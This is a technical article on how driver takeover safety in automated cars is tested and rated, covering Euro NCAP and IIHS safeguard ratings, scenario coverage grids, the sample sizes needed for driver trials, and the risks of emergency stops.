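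The balance principle has a gap because the engagement score sets no minimum for each part. A car with no points for driver monitoring could still earn the other 75 engagement points. It could also earn up to 90 for safety backup, since the protocol accepts prolonged steering inactivity as a sign of an unresponsive driver. With those 165 points, it would be rated Very Good if it drove well enough. In the star rating, however, Euro NCAP gives no monitoring points to a car that scores below half in either driver monitoring or driving collaboration.

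### How IIHS rates safeguards

IIHS rates only a system's safeguards, not how well it drives. For a good rating, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* requires the system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. The driver must start or confirm every lane change, whereas the new UN rules permit lane changes without either. The system must also be unavailable when the driver has switched off emergency braking or lane departure protection.

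IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024. Its list covers 14 systems in cars from model years 2021 to 2024, and none is good overall:

| Rating | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Marginal | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Poor | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

IIHS rated only Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive acceptable. It rated General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link marginal, and both Tesla systems poor. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the Tesla tests used software from before the company's December 2023 recall. These ratings may not apply to a new car.

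The overall rating is a poor guide to how well a system monitors the driver. Super Cruise is rated marginal overall despite a poor score for driver monitoring. Ford's BlueCruise has one of the two best monitoring scores and good reminders, but is rated poor overall because it does badly on the requirement that safety features stay on. The car in the San Antonio crash was a Mustang Mach-E, the model in which IIHS tested BlueCruise, and its driver did not brake despite the acceptable monitoring.

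The ratings put limited pressure on manufacturers because a car with a poor safeguard rating can still win the institute's main award. The award's 2026 requirements, listed in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, but not the safeguard ratings.

Euro NCAP and IIHS both assess the car's design using trained testers who know what is about to happen. Neither tests whether ordinary drivers who have supervised for half an hour respond to an obstacle that the car ignores. Their scores reward features that ought to help, and a few, such as cooperative steering, have some evidence behind them. But neither requires a car to show that, say, 95% of its drivers correct a staged error in time. Euro NCAP's protocol already has a place for such a result, since manufacturers that use additional strategies to keep drivers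 engaged must submit evidence that they work. The most direct evidence would be the share of drivers who intervene in an unannounced test where the automation fails without warning.

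## Covering the operational design domain with tests

A takeover result holds only for the conditions in which testers measured it. Engineers can't use the 28% crash rate from the Volvo track experiments, run at up to 70 km/h, to predict how many drivers would crash at 130 km/h in rain.

Conditions change both the time drivers need and the time they get. For example, a Level 3 car might travel at 100 km/h with drivers whose median takeover time is 3 seconds, with a *σ* of 0.5. On a dry day its sensors detect a blocked lane from 250 metres away, which gives drivers 9 seconds, and 1.4% of them are late. In heavy rain the sensors detect the same lane from only 120 metres away, which gives drivers 4.3 seconds, and their median takeover time rises to 3.5 seconds, so 34% are late. Even if the car slows to 80 km/h, 19% are late. Applying the dry-day figure to rain would underestimate the failures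 by a factor of more than ten at either speed.

### Building the grid

To divide the operational design domain into parts, the tester first lists the attributes that define it. ISO 34503 provides a standard vocabulary for describing a domain, and ISO 34504 lists matching tags for labelling scenarios, as de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp explain in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024). The tester then splits each attribute into ranges. For a motorway system, the grid might look like this:

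| Attribute | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Road | Straight; curved; junction or roadworks |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h; 60 to 100; 100 to 130 |
| Weather | Dry; light rain; heavy rain |
| Light | Day; low sun; night |
| Traffic | Light; moderate; dense |
| Connectivity | Live road data; stored map only; no position signal |
| Time since the driver last had control | Under 10 minutes; 10 to 45; over 45 |
| Driver's activity | Watching the road; film on the car's screen; phone in the hand |
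| Fatigue | Alert; tired; drowsy but awake |
| Eyewear | None; clear glasses; sunglasses |

A range is too wide if drivers or sensors perform very differently at its two ends. "Rain" is too wide, for example, because drizzle barely affects a camera but a downpour can blind it. An annex to United Nations Regulation 157 lists finer details that a tester can add, including lane width, gradient, the visibility of lane markings, and the direction and amount of light.

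The grid should also extend a little beyond the edge of the domain. A system designed for light rain requests a takeover when heavy rain begins, so its drivers often take over in conditions the domain excludes.

Lists that cover only the road, such as the one in ISO 34502, the main standard for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, leave out the last four rows. According to *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the ISO framework applies to limited-access highways and does not address misuse or the interface between people and machines. That limit is reasonable for judging how well the car drives, but it excludes takeovers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes human factors among its critical scenarios, but it covers driverless vehicles, which have no fallback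 user.

The driver's state belongs in the same test grid as road conditions because bad states and bad conditions tend to coincide. A driver who wears sunglasses and faces a low sun takes longer to make out the road, and the monitoring camera may be unable to see their eyelids. On a monotonous night drive, a drowsy driver reacts slowly, and the software may classify their half-open eyes as awake. A tester who measures takeover times with alert drivers at night, and the software's miss rates with tired drivers by day, never observes the two problems together.

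### From the grid to scenario classes

Ten attributes with three ranges each give 59,049 combinations. The tester can remove impossible ones, such as 130 km/h in dense traffic, and merge those that are unlikely to differ. Each remaining combination needs an event that prompts the takeover, such as a motorway exit, a fallen load or a failed sensor. The result is a list of scenario classes.

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is written in words, such as "roadworks at night in rain". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a first cone visible from 100 to 250 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 112 km/h and 140 metres. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) explains that the number of classes has to be finite and manageable, but each class usually contains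 an infinite number of concrete scenarios. Tests on tracks and roads therefore only sample a class. If the first cone is visible from 140 metres in every test, the results provide little evidence about how drivers would respond at 100 metres.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's research centre, recommends using both expert knowledge and data to identify the classes of scenarios. Experts derive scenarios from the system's design and from risk analysis, and the data come from ordinary driving, accident records and near accidents. Near accidents are particularly useful because they include situations that human drivers resolved by interacting with each other, and these situations may become accidents when the car is driving itself.

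### Counting hours and takeover requests

Ciuffo and colleagues separate the aim of leaving no type of situation out from the aim of knowing how often each one occurs. A tester needs both, and the second requires two counts for each class, the driving time and the number of takeover requests. Here are imaginary figures for 10,000 hours of Level 3 driving:

| Class | Hours | Requests per 100 hours | Requests | Share of time | Share of requests |
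|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 6,500 | 10 | 650 | 65% | 32.5% |
| Dry, night | 2,000 | 15 | 300 | 20% | 15% |
| Rain, day | 1,200 | 50 | 600 | 12% | 30% |
| Rain, night | 300 | 150 | 450 | 3% | 22.5% |
| All | 10,000 | | 2,000 | 100% | 100% |

Rain at night accounts for 3% of driving time but more than a fifth of takeover requests. If the tester assigned drivers in proportion to driving time, only 3 in every 100 would face it. Assigning them in proportion to requests would raise that to 22 or 23, which is closer to what owners will experience. Classes in which a late takeover could kill someone should get more drivers than their share of requests suggests, and every class needs enough trials to support a result of its own.

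Before launch, the manufacturer has to estimate these counts from test fleets, weather records and traffic data. After launch, it can take them from the cars, but drivers may avoid using the system in the rain, which would make rain rarer in the counts than if they trusted the car more. For a Level 2 system, the manufacturer instead has to count the times drivers stepped in.

Some classes will seem too unlikely to test. Ciuffo and colleagues advise keeping every generated scenario in the risk analysis, even those the analysts label implausible. An approval authority can then see that the manufacturer considered each scenario and why it did not test the implausible ones.

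### Lead time by class

Classes also differ in how early the car can send its request. These examples assume a speed of 130 km/h and the same drivers as before, with a median of 3 seconds:

| Event | How the car learns of it | Lead time | Drivers too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at the end of the route | Knows its position and the exit throughout | 2 minutes, if it gives notice 4.3 km ahead | Practically none |
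| Roadworks in live road data | Receives a message 2 km ahead | 55 s | Practically none |
| Roadworks missing from the data | Detects the cones 250 m ahead | 6.9 s | 5% |
| Load falls from a lorry 60 m ahead | Detects it as it lands | 1.7 s | 88% |
| Sudden spray blinds a sensor | Notices the loss of range | 10 s, if it can keep driving that long | 0.8% |

The grid lists the same roadworks twice, with and without live data, because the connection gives the driver 55 seconds to take over instead of 7. A test that always gives 55 seconds would not apply to a car with no mobile signal, or to roadworks set up an hour ago that are not yet in the data.

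Almost nine in ten drivers would be too slow to respond to a fallen load, so more driver tests would only confirm that drivers can't be relied on in this class. The manufacturer should test whether the car avoids the load by itself, and use drivers to test what happens afterwards, when the car may hand over control in disrupted traffic.

In spray, the driver has time to take over only if the car can hold its lane with impaired sensors. The takeover test and the test of the car's lane keeping therefore have to use the same intensity of spray. Otherwise the manufacturer may find that drivers need 8 seconds in heavy spray and that the car can hold its lane for 10 seconds in light spray, which doesn't show whether drivers have enough time in either condition.

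Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer must declare the takeover triggers. These are a good starting list of events to test, and an authority can check them against the classes of events the manufacturer tested.

### The careful driver in Regulation 157

An annex to Regulation 157 uses a simulated competent and careful human driver to determine which collisions the car must avoid when an event leaves too little time for a takeover. If the simulated driver would avoid the collision, the annex classes the scenario as preventable, and the car should avoid the collision too.

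The annex covers three critical scenarios. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the car. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and may reveal a stationary vehicle, as in San Antonio. In a deceleration, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

It offers two models of the driver. In the first, the driver only brakes, and only after recognising the danger. In a cut-in, this driver begins to assess the risk when the other vehicle has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds, and braking begins 0.75 seconds later, building up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). In the second, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² in comfortable situations and up to 6 m/s² in critical ones.

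These figures describe someone who is already driving attentively. A driver who follows the first model at 130 km/h starts braking 1.15 seconds after the danger begins and stops within about 138 metres on a dry road. In the example above, only about 3% of fallback users would take over within 1.15 seconds. A fallback user who takes the median 3 seconds and then brakes equally hard needs 205 metres to stop. A manufacturer therefore can't use the careful-driver model, which is a benchmark for the car, to predict what a fallback user will do.

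The benchmark's braking figures assume a road with full grip, and the annex leaves users to add parameters such as friction, curvature and lighting. The worked simulations stop at 60 km/h, although the regulation now allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

### The scenario annexes of the newer UN rules

Annex 7 of Regulation 185 and Annex 5 of Global Technical Regulation 26 cover scenarios. A working document listed by GlobalAutoRegs gives the annex the title "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach", where ODD stands for operational design domain. The manufacturer must use its own domain to identify the behaviours the car needs to be capable of, then use those behaviours to identify the scenarios.

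The annex covers much more than three motorway manoeuvres. According to session minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and the UN working party noted that the draft annex already listed animals' behaviour.

For the EU's driverless vehicles, Ciuffo and colleagues describe a similar method in three steps. The manufacturer lists the objects and events the car may meet, asks whether the car can detect and recognise each one, and then asks how the car should respond. For a deer on a motorway at night, the manufacturer would ask whether the sensors would detect it in time and whether the car should brake or swerve. A car with a fallback user needs a fourth step, which is to state whether the driver has any part in the response and how long they have to act.

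The approval authority also runs its own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal for guidance on Regulation 185, the choice of scenarios would depend on the feature, its domain and the manufacturer's safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026). The scenarios could lie inside the domain or at its boundary. Boundary tests are especially relevant to takeovers because leaving the domain is one of the main reasons for a takeover request.

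### Several meanings of "covered"

A manufacturer that claims 85% coverage may mean several things. If it tested only the two dry classes in the table of 10,000 hours, it covered 50% of the classes, 85% of the driving time and 47.5% of the takeover requests. For takeovers, the share of requests is the most informative of these figures, and here it is also the lowest.

A fourth measure counts pairs of conditions. It is useful because a full grid quickly becomes too large to test. Four attributes with three ranges each already give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every possible pair:

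| Test | Light | Weather | Traffic | Driver's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Light | Watching the road |
| 2 | Day | Light rain | Moderate | Film |
| 3 | Day | Heavy rain | Dense | Phone |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Moderate | Phone |
| 5 | Dusk | Light rain | Dense | Watching the road |
| 6 | Dusk | Heavy rain | Light | Film |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Dense | Film |
| 8 | Night | Light rain | Light | Phone |
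| 9 | Night | Heavy rain | Moderate | Watching the road |

Each test is a set of conditions in which many drivers have to take over. The four attributes can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of ranges, which gives 54 pairs of ranges. Each test contains six of these pairs, and the nine tests together contain all 54 exactly once. For example, heavy rain is tested with each kind of light, each level of traffic and each activity.

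However, the nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Night and heavy rain appear together only in test 9, where the driver is watching the road. If drivers can cope with using a phone at night or in heavy rain, but not at night in heavy rain, the nine tests won't reveal the problem. Covering every triple takes at least 27 tests. An option that needs fewer is to keep the nine and add tests for the few triples that look most dangerous.

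The same nine tests therefore cover 11% of combinations, 33% of triples and 100% of pairs. The gap between pair coverage and combination coverage widens with more attributes. For the ten-attribute grid, 15 tests can cover every pair but only 0.025% of the combinations.

Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, observe that engineers usually argue for coverage one factor at a time, or at most two or three together. They consider this too simple for traffic, where many vehicles interact. Covering pairs of factors is still a sensible minimum for driver tests, because each extra condition requires dozens of participants, whereas a computer can simulate thousands of traffic scenes overnight.

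### What researchers measured in scenario databases

Most published coverage measures deal with databases of recorded traffic, which engineers use as a source of test scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues applied theirs to more than 40,000 km of driving, which drones had filmed at six sites on German motorways. They sorted the recordings into ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and used 18 tags to describe the surrounding vehicles. Their tag-based measure is

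> coverage = Σ min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

where *N* is the number of recorded scenarios with a given tag in a given category, *n* is the number the tester wants, and the sum runs over every combination of tag and category. The minimum prevents a hundred thousand recordings of a common situation from making up for the absence of a rare one.

Coverage was 100% when *n*, the number of recordings required for each combination of tags, was 10. With *n* at 100, the published counts give an average coverage of about 97%, but nine of the 180 combinations have fewer than 100 recordings, and the rarest has 12. None of the tags describes light or weather, so the database could reach 100% without any recordings at night or in rain.

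The formula also works for takeover trials if *N* is the number of drivers tested in each class and *n* is the number required. If a manufacturer needs 50 drivers in each of four classes but has tested 200 in the first and none in the others, its coverage is 25%, even though it has tested the planned total number of drivers.

De Gelder and colleagues also found that at least one of their ten categories applied about 75% of the time. In the remaining time, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted any of the descriptions. Adding a single category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new data. They warn that vague categories such as "driving on a motorway" can have the same effect. Scenarios that automatic sorting falsely detects can also inflate the figure.

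Mühlenstädt and Bause compared real traffic with simulated traffic. They defined 18 typical patterns of vehicles, such as a platoon or a cut-out, and searched for them in 17,000 scenes recorded in six US cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. The patterns accounted for 62% of the road users. Cut-outs at intersections occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, while following another vehicle was more common in the simulator (42.3% against 31.8%). Even when a pattern occurred in both, the simulated scenes sometimes lacked common speeds, such as 12 to 15 m/s for neighbouring vehicles.

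They had generated the simulated traffic largely at random, and city streets differ from motorways, so these percentages don't apply to a well-designed takeover study. The comparison is still worth making when a tester stages takeovers in a simulator, because the tester chooses the surrounding traffic and can check whether it resembles the traffic in which the system will run.

Some researchers use software to group similar recordings instead of defining categories in advance. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that the coverage of such groups depends on whether the chosen variables are complete. For example, grouping can't reveal that sunglasses matter if nobody recorded the driver's eyewear.

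### Estimating what nobody has seen

However long the list of classes is, some events will belong to none of them. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how many, known as the Good–Turing estimate after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

> share of future events of unseen kinds ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of recorded events and *N*₁ the number that belong to classes seen exactly once. If 4 of 2,000 recorded takeover requests belong to classes seen only once, about 0.2% of future requests will be of kinds that the manufacturer has not yet met.

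The reasoning can be checked by removing each request in turn and seeing whether its class still appears among the other 1,999. For four of the 2,000 it does not, so each of those four would have been the first of its class had it come last. The estimate has the advantage of not requiring the total number of classes. De Gelder and colleagues reject one earlier measure because nobody knows the total number of types.

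For the earlier fleet of 100,000 cars with one request each a day, a share of 0.2% means 200 requests a day of kinds that nobody has tested. If the manufacturer allows 1% of takeovers to fail, and all 200 of these failed, they would make up a fifth of the failures allowed.

The estimate has three weaknesses. It rests on a count of only four, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large. It also depends on how finely the tester divides the classes. If "object on the road" is split into ladders, mattresses and tyres, more classes will have a single event and the estimate will rise. If everything is put in one class, the estimate will be zero. Finally, it assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so a record from a Spanish summer can't show how often snow will cause a takeover request in Norway.

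The estimate also doesn't show how dangerous the unseen events are. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the unknown hazardous ones are the hardest to deal with. Some of the 0.2% will be harmless, such as an unusual road sign that makes the car drive more cautiously. Others may give the driver only two seconds to take over. The manufacturer can prepare for the dangerous ones only in a general way, for example by making the car slow down early when it can't interpret its sensor data.

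### Is coverage of a list coverage of the road?

A manufacturer chooses the list of classes and then measures itself against it, so it can raise its score by leaving out difficult classes or making the classes vaguer. Researchers have proposed that a good measure should be able to reach 100% in practice, which is possible with a finite list but not with the unlimited variety of situations on a road.

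There is evidence that published lists of driving scenarios are incomplete. In September 2024, DGITM, the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, invited administrations and technical organisations to think up scenarios. According to DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), their lists went beyond those already published. DGITM acknowledges that generating scenarios cannot verify that designers omitted nothing, that the system has a response to every scenario, or that the response is safe.

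DGITM's answer is to use the list only to catch omissions. A regulator would publish families of common situations. If a manufacturer had ignored one that falls within its domain, the authority would have good reason to suspect that the manufacturer had not considered everything foreseeable. Passing every item would prove nothing by itself. If it did, the regulator would become responsible for having chosen the right scenarios, and DGITM wants that responsibility to stay with the manufacturer. Inside Global Tech expects authorities under the new UN rules to work in a similar way, by auditing whether the manufacturer's own analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. This is a convincing defence of lists for catching omissions, but it also means that no coverage percentage can measure safety.

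DGITM also proposes that manufacturers define a "severity envelope", the most extreme scenarios in each family, on the assumption that a car that copes with these also copes with the milder ones. This is plausible for braking, since a car that stops in time at 130 km/h will normally do so at 100. The assumption is much less reliable for drivers, because studies conflict on whether dense traffic speeds up or slows down takeovers, and a driver may be more alert in a downpour than on a dull, dry evening. Testers therefore can't assume which end of a range is harder for drivers and should test moderate conditions too.

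Lists of test scenarios work best where the domain is small and closed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out scenarios for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. They include placing the smallest object the car must detect in up to eight positions, such as behind a bend or just below a ramp. The authority can also demand further scenarios from the car's domain. Its right to add surprise scenarios would matter even more on a motorway network, which has far more possible situations than a car park.

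Another reply is to replace the list with a statistical description of the domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that the tree-like breakdowns of conditions common in the car industry are too simple for road traffic. A probabilistic model can represent how conditions occur together, such as rain with dense traffic, and testers can draw scenarios from it at random, which makes it harder to favour easy tests. But the model contains only the variables chosen for it, so sampling from it won't reveal a missing one.

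Even tests that cover the whole design domain can be insufficient, because drivers may use a system outside it. De Gelder and colleagues note that a car must cope with the conditions it actually meets, which ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain, and that researchers have yet to work out how to measure the difference between the two domains. The difference matters most at Level 2, where the driver has to recognise the design domain's boundary, so a Level 2 grid should cover everywhere drivers can switch the system on, including work zones like the one in Philadelphia.

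## How many trials are needed and how the measures combine

How many drivers a scenario class needs depends on the success rate the manufacturer wants to show and on how many drivers fail.

The simplest case is a test that every driver passes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* drivers all succeed is *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a spotless result would happen only 5% of the time:

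> lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If drivers take over successfully in 20 out of 20 trials, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on their success rate is 86%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 successes without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

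Each failure raises the number of drivers needed. Forster, Naujoks and Keinath (2021), in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces*, calculated the smallest samples:

| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest sample is also risky for the manufacturer. If 99.5% of drivers can handle a takeover, the system exceeds the 99% requirement but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 drivers without a failure. Testing 628 drivers and allowing two failures raises the chance of passing to 39%.

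### Where 20 out of 20 comes from

The car industry's 20-driver test comes from RESPONSE 3, a European project that delivered its code of practice in October 2006. If all 20 drivers pass, the result supports a claim that at least 85% of drivers would. The carmakers' association ACEA released a revised version of the code as the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems) (2009). EUCAR (2022), the carmakers' research council, has since published a code for automated driving that includes a chapter on controllability and customer trials.

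The rule calls for 20 drivers, although 19 would be enough. Forster and colleagues, who work at BMW, suspect that the rule assumes a two-sided test. But a conventional two-sided test would need 23 drivers, so 20 may have been chosen because it is a round number.

The 2009 code was written for systems that help a driver who stays responsible, and it doesn't cover a fallback user who is watching a film. It also offers two ways to prove controllability without testing ordinary drivers, through an expert panel or a recommendation from the development team. The 85% threshold is also low, since three drivers in 20 could fail to take over. It is below even the 90% that defines the "normally controllable" class in ISO 26262.

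Forster and colleagues recommend 59 participants as a reasonable sample, since four of them can fail and the result still supports a success rate of 85%. Larger studies are feasible, although Forster and colleagues consider more than 100 participants impossible and suggest expert assessment for higher success rates. The 129 takeover-time studies that Martens and Zhang summarise had 4,556 participants in total, about 35 each. A manufacturer that plans to sell 100,000 cars can afford to test 299 drivers for its most dangerous classes, and the specialists' ratings in the BMW simulator experiment varied too much to replace such tests.

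### Ways to pass by accident

A manufacturer can make the 20-driver test much weaker by repeating it. If only 90% of drivers can control a situation, the system has a 12% chance of passing one test. If the manufacturer runs the test up to five times, adjusting the warning sound after each failure, the chance of at least one pass is 48%, even if the adjustments make no difference.

Adding drivers after a failure has a similar effect, and Forster and colleagues advise against it. Suppose a tester starts with 20 drivers and, if one fails, adds ten more to reach the 30 that the table requires for one failure. A system that only 85% of drivers can control then passes 6.6% of the time instead of 3.9%. Before the trial, the tester should fix the sample size and the number of failures allowed.

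Counting failures separately for each criterion is another loophole, because it can understate how many drivers failed. Forster and colleagues suggest treating each criterion as its own test, which allows two of 45 participants to fail each one. With five criteria, ten different drivers could each fail one. The pass or fail rule for takeovers requires counting by driver, and ten failures among 45 drivers support a success rate of only about 65%.

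A sample percentage can overstate the share of the population that would meet a criterion. The US distraction guidelines, for example, pass a device if 21 of 24 participants (87.5%) meet the glance criteria, but the lower bound for the population share is about 71%.

### Several takeovers from each driver

Testers often have each driver take over several times, because recruiting people costs more than running another trial. But a slow driver tends to be slow every time, so eight takeovers by one person contain less information than one takeover by each of eight people. A common correction is

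> effective sample = *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *N* is the total number of takeovers, *k* the number per driver, and *r* how alike one driver's results are, from 0 (no more alike than two strangers') to 1 (identical).

The 2025 UK trial analysed 696 takeovers, eight from each of 87 drivers. If all 696 had succeeded and the runs were independent, the lower bound on the success rate would be 99.6%. With an *r* of 0.2, the effective sample would be 290 and the bound 99.0%. With an *r* of 1, the effective sample would be 87 and the bound 96.6%. A tester cannot estimate *r* from a trial with no failures, so they have to take it from another trial or assume the worst case, an *r* of 1. The correction also ignores the effect of practice.

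### Recruiting for rare states

Waiting for rare driver states such as sleep to occur naturally is impractical. To show that a monitoring system detects at least 95% of sleeping drivers, a tester needs 59 sleep episodes with no misses. If drivers fall asleep once in 2,000 hours, collecting 59 episodes takes about 118,000 hours of driving.

Testers therefore recruit people who are already tired, or keep them awake the night before. The share of drowsy drivers is then far higher in the trial than on the road, so testers have to weight the results to match real driving. Suppose 100 alert and 100 drowsy drivers take part, and 1% of the alert drivers and 10% of the drowsy ones fail. The raw failure rate is 5.5%. If drowsy drivers make up 4% of real takeovers, the weighted rate is 1.4%. The weighted rate depends as much on that 4% as on the trial results, and the 4% has to come from ordinary driving.

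### Borrowing strength from other classes

Showing a 99% success rate separately in each of ten classes takes at least 2,990 drivers. A multilevel model reduces that number by assuming that the classes resemble one another, so that results from each class inform the estimates for the others. If drivers in most classes fail about 2% of the time, such a model might treat a new class as if 50 drivers had already been tested and one had failed. If three of 20 real drivers then fail, the estimated failure rate is 4 in 70 (5.7%) instead of 3 in 20 (15%).

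That is sensible if the three failures were bad luck, but if drivers really are worse at taking over in night rain, the model obscures the most important result in the trial.

Another kind of model multiplies the effects of separate conditions. If 1% of drivers fail on a dry day, 2% on a dry night and 3% on a rainy day, it predicts that about 6% will fail on a rainy night. This assumes that rain triples the failure rate at night, as it does by day, and trials in dry darkness and daytime rain can't test that. The tester should put some drivers in the combined condition to check the prediction.

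A log-normal model can also be fitted to each driver's takeover time instead of a pass or fail result. With 60 drivers, a median of 3 seconds and a *σ* of 0.5, the estimated 99th percentile is 9.6 seconds, with an upper confidence limit of about 12 seconds. Pass or fail results from 60 drivers can't support a claim about 99% of drivers. The model's estimate is reliable only if the log-normal distribution also fits the slowest takeover times.

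### From test results to failures per hour

Proving safety simply by driving would take too long. According to the University of York, showing with 95% confidence that cars travel 3.85 million km between collisions takes 11.6 million km without one, and the count starts again after every change to the system. The alternative is to measure the parts and combine them. For a Level 3 system, the rate of failed takeovers per driving hour is

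> Σ *h* × *q* × [(1 − *u*) × *b* + *u* × *m*]

where the sum runs over the scenario classes. For each class, *h* is its share of driving time, *q* the number of takeover requests per hour, *u* the share of drivers who are unavailable, *b* the chance that an available driver takes over late or badly, and *m* the miss rate of the monitoring system.

The following numbers are invented, except that the late shares match the two groups of drivers with medians of 3 and 4.5 seconds and a 10-second lead time:

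| | Clear day | Night rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 90% | 10% |
| Takeover requests per hour | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Drivers unavailable | 1% | 4% |
| Unavailable drivers missed | 5% | 30% |
| Available drivers late | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Requests that fail | 0.84% | 6.5% |
| Failures per 1,000 hours of all driving | 0.38 | 3.24 |

On a clear day, the share that fail is 0.99 × 0.8% + 0.01 × 5%, or 0.84%. At night in rain, it is 0.96 × 5.5% + 0.04 × 30%, or 6.5%. The total is about 0.0036 failures an hour, or one in 280 hours. About 90% of these failures occur in the 10% of hours with night rain.

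Averaging each rate across conditions before multiplying hides this. The average failure rate weighted by driving time is 1.4%, and the average number of requests is 0.095 an hour. Their product is 1.3 failures per 1,000 hours, little more than a third of the true figure, because requests are more frequent in the conditions where drivers fail most often.

The example counts only late takeovers. A real calculation would use the share of drivers who break any part of the pass-or-fail rule, which is larger.

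### When the car has to stop by itself

According to BSI, the ISO standard for minimum risk manoeuvres defines five types, the simplest of which is braking without steering.

The United Nations' Regulation 157 is more demanding. It requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder, and otherwise in its own lane. The car normally may not start changing lanes in the first 3 seconds, and it must aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². A car braking steadily from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² stops after 9 seconds, which leaves about 6 seconds to find a gap. In dense traffic it may well stop in a live lane.

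"Minimum risk" is therefore a relative term. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the least risky state available can still be unacceptable, especially when a car stops in a motorway lane among much faster traffic. They suggest that a car should not drive itself on roads where its emergency stop would be unacceptable. Their argument rests on expert judgement, and they give no crash probabilities. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that surrounding traffic will adapt to a stationary vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

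English motorways offer some evidence on the danger of stopping in a live lane. On all-lane-running motorways, traffic uses the former hard shoulder as a lane, so a car that breaks down is more likely to stop among moving vehicles. The Independent reports that crashes involving stopped vehicles killed or seriously injured 0.19 people per hundred million vehicle miles on these roads between 2016 and 2020, compared with 0.09 on conventional motorways. Such crashes made up only 5.26% of collisions on all-lane-running motorways and 2.99% on conventional ones, according to National Highways' *Sunday Telegraph on stopped vehicles*. Across all crashes, National Highways' *Smart motorways third year progress report* found fewer deaths and serious injuries on all-lane-running motorways. The stopped-vehicle rates support the concern about live lanes, but they are per mile travelled, so they don't show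 how often a single stop ends in a crash.

Other drivers don't react predictably. In *Results of the behavioural simulation study*, Kaufmann, Ausserer and colleagues (2022) used virtual reality to show 81 people in Austria, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom a stopped car on a motorway. Most would have tried to pass it safely, but some would have slowed to walking pace to talk to the occupant, or stopped beside the car. Participants could not control their own vehicle, and the study was not designed to measure how common each reaction is.

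Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, had 35 drivers in a simulator encounter automated cars that were reacting to an obstacle. The drivers coped best when the car stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left, as its own driver might steer it, and worst when it stopped in its lane.

People inside the car can also make the stop more dangerous by intervening. In another of Karakaya's experiments, nearly two-thirds of 56 drivers intervened during at least one of two automatic stops, although the car could have handled both. Most steered left around the obstacle, and four collided with traffic. Blocking the pedals didn't help, because drivers still forced the steering wheel round. In a later experiment, the share of drivers who overtook on the left despite traffic there fell from 70% to 21% when a windscreen display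 recommended an action.

### Adding the stop to the sum

The chance of harm from the stop, *s*, multiplies the chance of each failure that ends in a stop. These failures include late takeovers and sleeping drivers the camera missed, because the car starts to stop whether or not the camera noticed that the driver was asleep. Bad takeovers need a separate chance of harm, because the driver already has control.

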